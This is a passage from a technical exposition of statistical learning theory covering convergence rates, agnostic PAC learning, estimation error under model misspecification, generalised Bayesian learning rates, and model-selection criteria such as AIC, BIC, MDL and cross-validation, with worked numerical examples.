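Squared loss meets the condition even with noise and misspecification if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The difference in squared loss between f and g is (f − g)(f + g − 2Y). If outputs and predictions lie between −1 and 1, the second factor is at most 4 in absolute value, so the square of the loss difference is at most 16(f − g)². In a convex class, the excess of f over g is at least the mean of (f − g)², so the condition holds with c = 16. Van Erven and colleagues report that log loss over a convex class also has the fast rate.

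Without convexity, empirical risk minimisation can lose the fast rate. Suppose Y is +1 with probability 0.505 and −1 otherwise, and the learner has 10,000 examples and no inputs. If it may predict any constant between −1 and 1, it predicts the sample mean, and its expected estimation error is 0.0001. If the class contains only −1 and +1, the learner picks the wrong one about 16 per cent of the time. The wrong choice has an estimation error of 0.04, so the expected estimation error is about 0.006. Van Erven and colleagues describe intermediate rates of the form (complexity/n)^α, where α lies between ½ and 1 and depends on how tightly the excess risk controls the variance.

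The difference matters in practice. The table compares the two rates for d = 100, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Examples n | Slow rate √(d/n) | Fast rate d/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

At the slow rate, a learner needs a million examples to reach the error that the fast rate gives with 10,000.

### Exact benchmarks for parametric models

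For models with d adjustable parameters, we often know the constant as well as the rate. Consider least-squares regression on d inputs when the true relationship is linear and the noise has variance σ². If the new cases have the same inputs as the training examples, the expected estimation error is

σ²d/n

Each parameter adds σ²/n to the estimation error. In the bin example, k fitted constants and a noise variance of 0.25 likewise gave an estimation error of 0.25k/n, plus a small addition for misfit.

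New cases usually have new inputs, which raises the error somewhat. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, the error is σ²d/(n − d − 1). In *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, Mourtada (2019) proves that no method can guarantee an error below σ²d/(n − d + 1) for every linear target, whatever the distribution of the inputs. He also shows that ordinary least squares has the lowest possible worst-case error when the model is well specified. With 10,000 examples, 100 parameters and σ² = 1, both formulas and the simple benchmark σ²d/n give about 0.01. With only 200 examples, the benchmark gives 0.5 but the Gaussian formula gives 1.01, so the benchmark is reliable only when n is much larger than d.

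For maximum likelihood under log loss, the benchmark is

d/(2n) nats

where a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. Estimating a coin's chance of heads, q, shows where it comes from. If the estimate is off by a small amount u, the KL divergence is about u²/(2q(1 − q)). The mean square of u after n tosses is q(1 − q)/n, so the expected divergence is 1/(2n), whatever q is. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, set out the general argument: for a smooth, well-specified model, 2n times the excess risk approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has a mean of d. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the cost is 0.005 nats per prediction. Under misspecification, another quantity takes the place of d.

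The two benchmarks are consistent because, in a Gaussian model with known noise variance σ², log loss is squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Dividing σ²d/n by 2σ² gives d/(2n).

### Why no learner can do better in the worst case

An upper bound might be high only because the proof is crude or the algorithm is poor. Lower bounds rule this out by constructing a set of data sources and showing that every learner does badly on at least one of them.

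For an example of the slow rate, let the inputs be 100 equally likely points, and let the class contain all labellings of them, so that d = 100. Each point's label is "plus" with probability 0.55 or 0.45, chosen by a coin toss that the learner doesn't see. With 10,000 examples, the learner sees about 100 labels per point. The majority label is the best possible guess, but it is wrong about 16 per cent of the time, and each wrong guess raises the risk at that point by 0.1. The expected estimation error is therefore about 0.016, and no algorithm can lower it. If n grows and the gap between these probabilities and 0.5 shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), the chance of a wrong guess stays the same, so the error also falls in proportion to √(d/n), which is the slow rate.

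Without noise, errors come from inputs that the sample misses. If 99 of the points have a probability of 1/10,000 each and the remaining point has the rest, a sample of 10,000 misses each rare point with probability 0.37, and the learner can then only guess its label. The expected risk is about 0.0018, roughly a fifth of d/n.

For a class of infinite VC dimension, no rate holds for every data source. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give a "no free lunch" theorem for unrestricted targets: for any sample size and any learner, there is a data source with zero Bayes risk on which the learner's expected risk is almost ½.

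### Agnostic learning

A guarantee is agnostic if it does not assume that any member of the class is correct. The learner's error only has to be within ε of the best member's, with probability at least 1 − δ. Researchers call this agnostic PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. The sample complexity is the number of examples the learner needs to meet this guarantee.

For binary classification, this number is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², and empirical risk minimisation achieves it. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about a million examples, ignoring constant factors. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, proves that the same order is optimal for classes whose members may leave some inputs unlabelled.

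If some member of the class makes no errors, the optimal sample size drops to order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, but empirical risk minimisation may need more. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) gives the standard guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, which multiplies d by an extra factor of ln(1/ε), about 4.6 at ε = 0.01. Bagging, which trains on many random resamples of the data and takes a vote, is one method that avoids this factor.

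Between these cases lies a class whose best member has a small but positive risk, L*. Until 2026 no one knew whether a single learner could be optimal for every L*. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed one. Its risk exceeds L* by at most a constant times

√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n

and a lower bound of the same form holds for every learner. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, and leaving out the constant and δ, the expression is 0.01 when L* = 0, 0.02 when L* = 0.01, and 0.042 when L* = 0.1. A best-in-class risk of only one per cent thus doubles the error. However, the constant in the theorem is 200 million. Even in the noiseless case, the guarantee falls below 1 only after more than 20 billion examples, so the result settles how the error scales without giving a usable figure.

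In all these results, L* may be positive because the labels are noisy or because the class is misspecified. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) isolates misspecification by assuming that every input has one fixed label, given by a function that may lie outside the class. Without noise, the fast rate returns only if the class has a finite diameter K, the largest number of inputs on which two members disagree. If K is infinite, the sample complexity still grows as 1/ε². If K is finite, a learner that combines empirical risk minimisation with memorising the training labels needs about K^(1/3)d^(2/3)/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors and terms in δ. With d = 100, K = 100,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 100,000 examples, a tenth of the general figure.

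The lower bound shows why fixed labels can be as hard to learn from as noisy ones. Its construction spreads a little probability over very many points and sets each point's label by tossing a slightly biased coin. Each label is then fixed, but the learner sees few of the points, and the labels it sees look like coin tosses. The improvement for finite K also applies only in limited cases, because most pairs of predictors with continuous inputs disagree on infinitely many points, as two lines in a plane usually do.

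### Guarantees for every data source, and data with structure

Critics object that a bound covering every data source must allow for sources that never occur in practice. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of distributions on Cantor sets, which are fractals made of disconnected points. The uniform-convergence bound must also allow for the predictor in the class whose training error differs most from its true error, even though a sensible learning algorithm is unlikely to choose it. The resulting bounds can be too loose to be useful. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, von Luxburg and Schölkopf's explicit VC bound on the estimation error is above 1, although zero-one loss never exceeds 1. In the deliberately difficult example with 100 points, the error was 0.016.

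Real data usually have structure that makes learning easier. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a central lesson of the field is that dimensionality "is rarely the fundamental obstacle". For example, if only a few of a thousand inputs matter, a method that looks for sparse solutions, which use only a few inputs, can succeed with far fewer examples than the number of inputs suggests.

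The reply is that the bounds are meant as guarantees. Someone who does not know the data source cannot verify that it is smooth, sparse or nearly noiseless, and a guarantee that depends on a false assumption is misleading. Since the lower bounds match the upper bounds up to constants, any substantially better guarantee has to assume something about the source. I find this a convincing defence of the rates, but it does not make the bounds good forecasts of the error on a particular dataset.

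The defence also fails for a learner that fits noisy training labels exactly. Its empirical risk is zero, so the gap for its predictor is at least the Bayes risk at every sample size. Bartlett and colleagues show that bounds of this type never fall below a constant for such learners, even when the predictor is good.

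## How misspecification raises estimation error

Misspecification error and estimation error add up to the excess risk, but they are not independent of each other. In the bin example, the misfit of the steps added a little to the estimation error, and removing the noise isolates this effect. Suppose Y equals X exactly. A learner that fits a straight line finds the true one from any two different inputs, and its estimation error is then zero. A learner with two bins also has two parameters, but the outputs it averages still differ, because their inputs lie at different points of the bin. Setting the noise variance to zero in the earlier formula gives

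estimation error = 1/(12kn)

With two bins and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.00004. It is above zero for every n, and the learner's misfit is the only source of randomness.

Without noise, adding bins lowers the estimation error, even though larger models usually have higher estimation error. Each new bin adds a constant to estimate, but the outputs within each bin vary less. With a little noise, the estimation error falls at first and then rises as bins are added. If the noise variance is 0.0001, the error is lowest at about 29 bins.

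### Curvature and gradient covariance

The d/(2n) benchmark for maximum likelihood needs a similar correction. White's analysis of misspecified models uses two matrices, both evaluated at the pseudo-true parameter, the value that minimises the KL divergence. The curvature J is the expected matrix of second derivatives of the log loss, and measures how steeply the risk rises as the parameters move away from that value. The gradient covariance V measures how much the gradient of the loss varies across examples.

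At the fitted parameters, the average gradient over the sample is zero. At the pseudo-true parameters, it is a random vector with mean zero and covariance V/n. Moving the parameters by a small amount u changes the average gradient by about Ju, so the distance between the fitted and pseudo-true parameters is about J⁻¹ times that random vector. Its covariance is

J⁻¹VJ⁻¹/n

which statisticians call the sandwich covariance. A displacement of u raises the risk by about ½uᵀJu, and averaging this over samples gives

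estimation error ≈ trace(J⁻¹V)/(2n)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In a well-specified model J equals V, so the trace is d and the formula reduces to the old benchmark. In a misspecified model, as Mourtada and Gaïffas point out, the trace depends on the data source and can typically be arbitrarily large.

The model treats the two glued coins as independent. At the pseudo-true value q = ½, J is 8 and V is 16 times the variance of the number of heads. Under the model that variance would be ½, which would make V equal to J. The true variance is 1, so V is 16, the trace is 2, and the estimation error is 1/n instead of 1/(2n). The error doubles because each throw provides only as much information as one coin toss, while the model assumes two independent tosses.

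Misspecification can also lower the estimation error. If the glue made the coins always land on opposite sides, every throw would show one head, so V would be zero and a single throw would give q = ½ exactly.

With several parameters, estimation error depends on where the misfit occurs as well as on its size. For the straight line fitted to x² without noise, the misfit has a mean square of 1/180. Treating it as ordinary noise in the benchmark σ²d/n gives an estimation error of 1/(90n). The sandwich covariance gives a larger value, 1/(70n), because the misfit is largest at the ends of the interval, where each example has the most influence on the slope.

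White also used the equality of J and V in well-specified models to construct tests for misspecification. If estimates of the two matrices differ by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong. Equal matrices don't show that the model is right, because a wrong model can happen to have them too.

### Takeuchi's criterion and AIC

The same trace determines how much a model's training loss understates its population risk. On average, the fitted model's training loss is trace(J⁻¹V)/(2n) below the risk of the best-in-class predictor, and its population risk is the same amount above that risk, so the expected gap is trace(J⁻¹V)/n. Kei Takeuchi's 1976 criterion estimates this gap from the data and adds it to the average training loss, so that models can be compared on their estimated population risk.

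Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which is more widely used for comparing models, adds d/n instead. This is correct if J equals V, so AIC in effect assumes that misspecification is negligible. For the glued coins, it adds 1/n when the true gap is 2/n. However, AIC's penalty needs only a parameter count, while Takeuchi's needs estimates of both matrices. With 100 parameters, each matrix has 5,050 distinct entries, and the estimated trace can be unreliable in small samples.

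### Non-convex classes and near-ties

The estimation error given by the trace formula still shrinks as 1/n, but misspecification can also make the error shrink more slowly. The formula assumes that there is one best parameter value and that the risk rises in every direction away from it. A non-convex class may instead have two members that are far apart and almost equally far from the target.

This happened in the earlier example, where Y is +1 or −1 and the class contains only those two constants. The mean of Y is 0.01, almost halfway between them. If the mean moved to the midpoint, the two members' risks would become equal, but the variance of the difference between their losses would stay at about 16. The Bernstein condition requires this variance to shrink along with the difference in risk, so it fails near the midpoint, and choosing the wrong member can raise the risk by about 4/√n.

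Such near-ties cannot occur in a convex class. The class contains the midpoint of any two members, and under squared loss the midpoint's excess risk is the average of theirs minus a quarter of the squared distance between them. If two distant members were both nearly the best, their midpoint would have lower risk than the best member, which is impossible. The nearly best members must therefore be close together, and mistaking one for another adds little error.

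Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998) generalized this in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*. A learner that must choose from a non-convex class needs on the order of 1/ε² examples in the worst case to come within ε of the best predictor in the class. If the class is convex and has finite pseudo-dimension (a version of the VC dimension for real-valued predictors), about 1/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

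The original proof contained an error, but Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (2008) showed in *Correction to "The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss"* that the lower bound still holds in many cases, including all the examples in the first paper. One example is the class of networks with a fixed number of step-function units, which is not convex because the average of two ten-unit networks generally needs twenty units.

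The slow rate is also a worst case. *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* proves that fast rates still hold for most targets, depending on how far the target is from targets with more than one best approximation. In the example, where the mean is 0.01 from the midpoint, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 examples cuts the chance of picking the wrong constant from 16 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

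### Improper learning: predictions outside the class

A learner can avoid the near-tie by predicting something between the two members. Such a learner is improper, meaning that its predictions may lie outside the class it is compared with. In the example, predicting the sample mean gives a risk of about 1.00, while the best member of the class has a risk of 1.98, so R(h) − R(g) is about −0.98. Estimation error cannot be negative for a predictor inside the class, but an improper learner can also remove part of the misspecification error.

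An early version of this remedy is to learn the convex hull of the class, which contains all weighted averages of its members. *The Importance of Convexity in Learning with Squared Loss* gives a sample-size bound of order 1/ε² for learning the hull, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is no worse than the worst case for the original class, and the hull's misspecification error is never larger than that of the original class.

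Mourtada and Gaïffas developed an improper method for log loss, the Sample Minmax Predictor. To predict the label of a new input, it adds the input to the training data with one possible label, refits the model, and records the probability that the refitted model gives to that label. It repeats this for every possible label and rescales the recorded probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in three tosses. Maximum likelihood gives tails a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite if tails comes up. Refitting with a fourth head gives heads a probability of 1, and refitting with a tail gives tails a probability of ¼. After rescaling, the prediction is 0.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails.

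In this coin example the prediction is still a member of the class, but in regression it generally is not. For linear regression with Gaussian noise of known variance, Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the method's expected risk exceeds that of the best member by at most twice the optimal worst-case excess for well-specified data. This bound holds no matter how badly the linear model fits. No method that always predicts with a member of the class can have such a guarantee.

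The gain is larger in logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. If the inputs have length at most R and the coefficient vector has length at most B, a version of the method that penalizes large coefficients has excess risk of order (d + B²R²)/n relative to the best member of the class. An estimator inside the class cannot in general improve on the smaller of BR/√n and d·exp(BR)/n. With d = 100, BR = 10 and a million examples, these rates are 0.0002 for the method and 0.01 for an estimator inside the class, ignoring constants. The method needs more computation because each new prediction requires fitting two more logistic regressions.

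### When a Bayesian posterior favours bad predictors

A Bayesian learner is usually improper too. It multiplies the prior probability of each member of the class by the likelihood of the data under that member, then rescales the results to obtain the posterior. It predicts with the posterior-weighted average of the members, which can have a low log loss even when most members are poor predictors.

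Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed by experiment that this can happen in ordinary linear regression. The learner averaged over models with between 0 and 50 inputs, using standard priors. The true mean of Y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs. All the models wrongly assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. Each example had a 50% chance of being "easy", with all inputs and the output exactly zero. Otherwise, it had random inputs and noise of variance 1/20. The best model in the class therefore had the correct four coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over both kinds of example.

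The class contained the true mean function, so its misspecification error under squared loss was zero, and the easy examples lay exactly on that function. Yet the posterior favoured models with far too many inputs. In Grünwald and van Ommen's longer 2014 version of the paper, the learner's squared risk was about three times the best member's until the sample reached about 100 examples. The learner eventually recovered, but much later when the largest model had 100 inputs instead of 50. When the noise really was constant, standard Bayesian regression did very well with either maximum number of inputs.

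The cause was a difference between single members and their average. A single member with a log loss close to the best possible also has a squared error close to the best possible, but an average of members may not. In a version of the experiment with polynomials, the average prediction had a very small variance at the easy point and a much larger one elsewhere. No single member can match this, because each has the same variance everywhere. The average's log loss improved more on the easy examples than it worsened on the others, where the predicted mean was wrong.

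The average has a lower total log loss on the data than the best member, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. At around 90 examples, a lead as large as the average's would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, if the model and prior had been right. A known theorem guarantees that the average's log loss will be at most slightly higher than the best member's, even under misspecification, but not that the posterior will concentrate near the best member. The failure can occur only when the class of probability distributions is not convex. Linear regression models are not convex because an average of two bell curves can have two peaks.

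### Lowering the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to give the data less weight. A generalised posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

A generalised posterior raises the likelihood to the power of a learning rate η, so it is the standard posterior when η = 1 and the prior when η = 0. In a single regression with a suitable Gaussian prior, the posterior mean of the coefficients equals the ridge regression estimate with penalty 1/η, so lowering η penalises large coefficients more heavily. If η is small enough, the posterior concentrates near the best member of the model even under misspecification, although this takes about 1/η times as much data.

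The right η is hard to find. Choosing it by the log loss of the average fails, because hypercompression makes that loss low at the rates that cause the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm goes through the examples in order for each candidate η. For each example, it computes the posterior from the earlier ones and records the expected log loss of a single member drawn at random from that posterior. It then selects the η with the lowest total loss. Single members cannot benefit from hypercompression, so a low total means the posterior favours members that predict well on their own. In the main experiment, SafeBayes selected an η of about 0.4 in most runs. It predicted far better than the standard posterior on the misspecified data and almost as well on the correctly specified data.

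It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and did not prove that the standard posterior would fail forever with unlimited inputs. One of the priors they tried avoided the failure when half of the examples were easy, but not when the share of easy examples was somewhat higher. However, they cite a preliminary study by Rianne de Heide that found the same overfitting in temperature records from Seattle and air pollution records from London. The problem is also not specific to Bayesian methods, since AIC and several forms of cross-validation chose models poorly on Grünwald and van Ommen's data.

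McLatchie and Fong (2024) raise a more general objection in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. They prove that the learning rate has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples, so the best rate is not well defined. Their result applies once the posterior has concentrated, whereas the failure in the regression experiment occurs because the posterior has not yet concentrated. The findings are therefore compatible and together suggest that the repair is useful mainly when the sample is small relative to the model. Grünwald and van Ommen also acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot handle every problem that misspecification causes.

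A lower learning rate can be useful for a different reason even after the posterior has concentrated. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews results showing that in large samples the posterior is centred on the pseudo-true parameter but has covariance J⁻¹/n instead of the sandwich covariance. For the glued coins, the posterior variance of q is 1/(8n), while the variance of the estimate across samples is 1/(4n). An interval with 95 per cent posterior probability therefore contains the pseudo-true value in only about 83 per cent of samples. A learning rate of ½ doubles the posterior variance to 1/(4n), which matches the variance of the estimate.

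A single rate generally cannot correct several parameters at once. If a model covers one glued pair of coins and one ordinary pair, each with its own q, the glued pair needs a rate of ½ and the ordinary pair a rate of 1. Jewson describes alternatives that match the whole sandwich covariance, for example by adjusting the curvature of the log-likelihood separately in each direction.

Statisticians have not agreed on how to set the learning rate. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) and *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) both address how to choose it from data. The best rate also depends on the kind of misfit. In the regression experiment, the standard posterior overfitted, but *Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports a physical model whose standard posterior underfitted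 measurements of an expansion coefficient. A reweighted posterior gave a better fit in both cases.

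## Choosing capacity for a fixed amount of data

A larger hypothesis class has a lower misspecification error but usually a higher estimation error, so for a fixed amount of data some intermediate capacity gives the lowest risk. In the bin example, both errors have exact formulas, so we can calculate this capacity.

### The best number of bins

The table gives the errors for 1,000 examples.

| Bins k | Misspecification error | Estimation error | Excess risk |
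|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0005 | 0.0214 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 | 0.0046 |
| 9 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 | 0.0033 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 0.0052 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |

Nine bins give the lowest excess risk. Two bins give 6.5 times as much, and 100 bins give 7.6 times as much. The choice need not be exact, because anywhere from 7 to 11 bins gives an excess risk within 6 per cent of the minimum.

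For a general formula, suppose the misspecification error is a·k^(−p) for some constants a and p, and each unit of capacity adds b/n to the estimation error. (The second assumption fails for some models with more parameters than examples.) The excess risk is then

a·k^(−p) + b·k/n

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives p·a·k^(−p) = b·k/n, and therefore

k = (p·a·n/b)^(1/(p+1))

In the bin example, a = 1/12, p = 2 and b = 0.25, if we ignore the small effect of misfit on the estimation error. The best k is then (2n/3)^(1/3), which is 8.7 for 1,000 examples.

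At the optimum, the estimation error is p times the misspecification error, whatever the values of a, b and n. In the bin example, the estimation error is about twice the misspecification error. The errors are unequal because the optimum is the point where a small increase in k raises the estimation error as much as it lowers the misspecification error. Using seven bins would make the two errors nearly equal, but the excess risk would be 5 per cent higher than at the optimum.

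### Learning curves that cross

A learning curve shows how the risk of one model falls as the sample grows. The curves for two bins and nine bins cross at about 87 examples.

| Examples n | Excess risk, k = 2 | Excess risk, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0317 | 0.0462 |
| 87 | 0.0271 | 0.0270 |
| 1,000 | 0.0214 | 0.0033 |
| 10,000 | 0.0209 | 0.0013 |

Below the crossing, the smaller model predicts better even though its best-in-class predictor is much worse. An analyst who compared the two models in a pilot study of 50 examples would choose two bins, and keeping that choice for the full dataset of 1,000 would give more than six times the necessary excess risk. The best number of bins grows as the cube root of n, so a thousand times as much data justifies only ten times as many bins.

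### Nonparametric rates

Substituting the best k into the excess risk shows that the minimum falls in proportion to n^(−p/(p+1)). When a learner divides a d-dimensional cube into K cells and the target has smoothness s, the misspecification error falls as K^(−2s/d), so p = 2s/d and

excess risk ∝ n^(−2s/(2s+d))

For one input and a target with a bounded slope (s = 1), this rate is n^(−2/3). Barron notes that Ibragimov and Hasminskii, Stone and others showed that the rate is minimax, meaning that no learner can guarantee a faster one for all targets of smoothness s.

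With 20 inputs and s = 1, the rate is n^(−1/11). Making the error ten times smaller then takes 10¹¹ times as many examples, because the learner needs 10¹⁰ times as many cells and ten times as many examples in each. Here p is 0.1, so at the optimum the estimation error is a tenth of the misspecification error. Adding cells without more data would still increase the total error, because the estimation error would rise by more than the misspecification error fell.

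### Barron's bound for neural networks

Barron's 1994 paper finds a much better rate for networks with one hidden layer, by restricting the targets to functions with a finite C, the frequency-weighted amplitude in his earlier bound. In his notation n is the number of units and N is the number of examples. The expected squared error, beyond the noise, is at most of order

C²/n + (nd/N) ln N

The first term is Barron's earlier bound on the misspecification error. For the second, he rounds the weights to a fine grid, which leaves finitely many networks of each size. A network has n(d + 2) + 1 weights, so the logarithm of the number of networks is of order nd ln N, and dividing by N gives the estimation term. The slow rate for non-convex classes does not contradict his result, because his bound can exceed the best network's error by a constant factor.

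The bound is smallest when n is of order C·√(N/(d ln N)), where it is of order C·√(d ln N/N). Because p is 1 here, the two terms are equal at the optimum. With 20 inputs, a million examples and C = 1, and ignoring constants, the best size is about 60 units and each term is about 0.017. Using a hundred times as many examples would reduce the bound by a factor of almost nine. If we knew only that the target had a bounded slope, the same increase would improve the minimax rate by a factor of only 1.5.

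The limits of the earlier bound still apply. C can grow exponentially with d, and the theorem describes the network with the lowest training error (or penalised training error), which a practical training algorithm may not find.

### Why training loss cannot choose the size

In practice the target and the noise are unknown, so neither error can be calculated. Training loss alone is not enough to choose the capacity, because it keeps falling as capacity grows. With 1,000 examples, the expected training losses for 2, 9 and 100 bins are 0.270, 0.249 and 0.225, while the population risks are 0.271, 0.253 and 0.275.

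In *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, Arlot and Celisse (2009) define the ideal penalty as the gap between a fitted predictor's population risk and its training loss. In the bin example, this gap averages twice the estimation error, as it does in the derivation of Takeuchi's criterion. Because the gap is unknown, penalty methods add an estimate or upper bound of it to the training loss and select the model with the lowest sum.

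### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation in 1974. The learner fixes a series of classes in advance, finds the empirical risk minimiser in each, and adds a penalty to its empirical risk. The penalty bounds the largest gap between population and empirical risk in the class, so the sum is an upper bound on the minimiser's population risk rather than an estimate of it.

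The guarantee is an oracle inequality, which compares the selected predictor with the choice of an imaginary oracle who knows the population risks. For zero-one loss and classes with VC dimensions d₁, d₂ and so on, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, prove that the expected excess risk is at most

min over k of [misspecification error of class k + √((dₖ ln(2n) + ln 4)/n) + √(2 ln k/n)] + 1/√n

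The learner therefore does almost as well as if it had known which class gave the best trade-off between misspecification error and the VC bound. The proof first shows that, with high probability, none of the fitted predictors has a risk much higher than its penalised training loss. The term with ln k makes this possible even for infinitely many classes. The selected predictor has the lowest penalised training loss. For any class k, the fitted predictor's training loss is no higher than that of the best-in-class predictor, whose expected training loss equals its risk.

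Because the penalty must be large enough for every data source, the method will often select too small a class on an ordinary one. Suppose class k has VC dimension k and there are 1,000 examples. Moving from dimension 10 to dimension 20 raises the penalty from 0.35 to 0.47, so the method accepts the larger class only if the training error falls by at least 12 percentage points.

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi also study penalties computed from the data. One is the maximal discrepancy, the largest difference between any class member's error on the first half of the sample and its error on the second. The learner can compute it by flipping the labels in one half and minimising empirical risk.

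Empirical comparisons have not settled how much the pessimism matters. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman reported in 2001 that structural risk minimisation selected regression models poorly and that models chosen by AIC predicted better. *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression* re-examined that finding and noted the lack of consensus on the best method, even for linear estimators.

### AIC and BIC

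AIC and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both start from the maximised likelihood L of a model with d parameters:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2d

BIC = −2 ln L + d ln n

AIC and BIC both select the model with the lowest value of the criterion. AIC estimates 2n times the expected log loss on new data, where n is the sample size, assuming that misspecification is negligible. BIC approximates −2 times the log of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the whole sample, averaged over a prior on its parameters.

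If one candidate model is correct, BIC is consistent, meaning that its probability of selecting the smallest correct model tends to 1 as the sample grows. AIC is not consistent, because its penalty for an extra parameter stays at 2. In large samples, a useless parameter raises 2 ln L by a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 2 with probability 0.16 however large the sample is. BIC's penalty grows with the sample. For 1,000 examples it is 6.9, and the probability of exceeding it is 0.009. An analyst who considered all subsets of 50 useless, uncorrelated inputs would keep about eight with AIC and usually none with BIC.

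The comparison reverses when no candidate is correct, as in the bin example. With a known noise variance of 0.25, AIC adds 0.5k/n to the mean squared training error and BIC adds 0.25k ln n/n. For 1,000 examples, the expected value of AIC is lowest at nine bins, which is the best choice. The expected value of BIC is lowest at five, where the excess risk is 40 per cent higher. For a million examples, the lowest values are at 87 bins for AIC and 37 for BIC, and the excess risk with 37 bins is 2.1 times the minimum. This ratio keeps growing with n, because BIC's penalty per parameter grows relative to the estimation error that each parameter adds.

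AIC, by contrast, is asymptotically efficient in such cases, meaning that the ratio of its selected model's excess risk to that of the best candidate tends to 1. This guarantee requires that the number of candidates grow no faster than a power of n. With exponentially many candidates, some bad model will have a low score by chance, so the penalty must be heavier.

*Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) compared the criteria on simulated time series. The candidates were autoregressive models, which predict each value from the previous k values, with k up to 15. Efficiency is the best candidate's excess risk divided by the selected model's, and the table gives the average over 100 series of 500 values each.

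| Process behind the data | AIC | BIC | Bridge criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, order 3 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Moving average (no candidate correct) | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Autoregressive, order 10 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

In the last row, BIC does worse than AIC even though the correct model is among the candidates. With 500 values, estimating all ten coefficients adds more error than omitting the weakest of them, so a smaller, misspecified model predicts better. Even when the true model is a candidate, BIC is therefore the better criterion for prediction only if the sample is large enough for that model to predict best.

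The bridge criterion penalises small models heavily, like BIC, and large ones more lightly. It is asymptotically efficient whether or not a candidate is correct, and consistent when one is. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) instead proposes an index, computed from the data, that indicates which case applies and so whether to use AIC or BIC. Yang proved in 2005 that no consistent method can also achieve the best worst-case rate of prediction error, and this limit applies to both approaches.

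For prediction, AIC is usually safer than BIC because candidate models are rarely exactly correct in practice. Ding and colleagues give an example that favours BIC, in which medical researchers must decide which genes to study in costly experiments. Avoiding false leads matters more to these researchers than gaining the last few per cent of accuracy.

### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle selects the model that gives the shortest code for the data. An outcome assigned probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to encode, so better predictions give shorter codes. A two-part code first describes a fitted member of the model, then uses that member to encode the data.

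*Theory as data compression* (2026) uses a refinement, the normalised maximum likelihood code. This code gives each possible sample a probability proportional to L, the sample's likelihood under the member of the model that fits it best. The code length is −log₂ L plus log₂ of the normalising constant, which is the sum of L over all possible samples. A model that can fit many different samples well has a large constant, so the second term measures capacity.

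Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. A model that fixes the chance of heads at ½ uses 10 bits to encode the tosses. A model with an adjustable chance uses 8.8 bits for the data and 2.2 for its capacity, for a total of 11.0, so the fixed model gives the shorter description. With eight heads, the adjustable model's total drops to 9.4 bits, which is shorter than the fixed model's 10.

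The code guarantees compression, in that its worst-case excess length over the model's best member in hindsight is the smallest of any code. It does not exist if the normalising constant is infinite, as it is for a normal distribution whose mean can be any number. In large samples, the capacity term for a smooth model with d parameters grows like ½d ln n nats, which is equivalent to BIC's penalty because BIC's scale is twice as large. The method therefore tends to choose models that are too small for prediction when none is correct. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) describes a newer code, the switch distribution, that comes close to combining the best of AIC and BIC.

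Barron used a related criterion to choose the size of a network when C is unknown. He penalised each network by the length of a code for its weights, and proved that the resulting error has the same order as if C had been known. His proof multiplies the code length by a larger factor than the standard principle does.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates risk on examples that the learner did not use for training. The V-fold version divides the data into V parts, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining part, repeats this for each part, and averages the losses. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the case V = n. Cross-validation does not require a likelihood, the noise variance or a measure of capacity.

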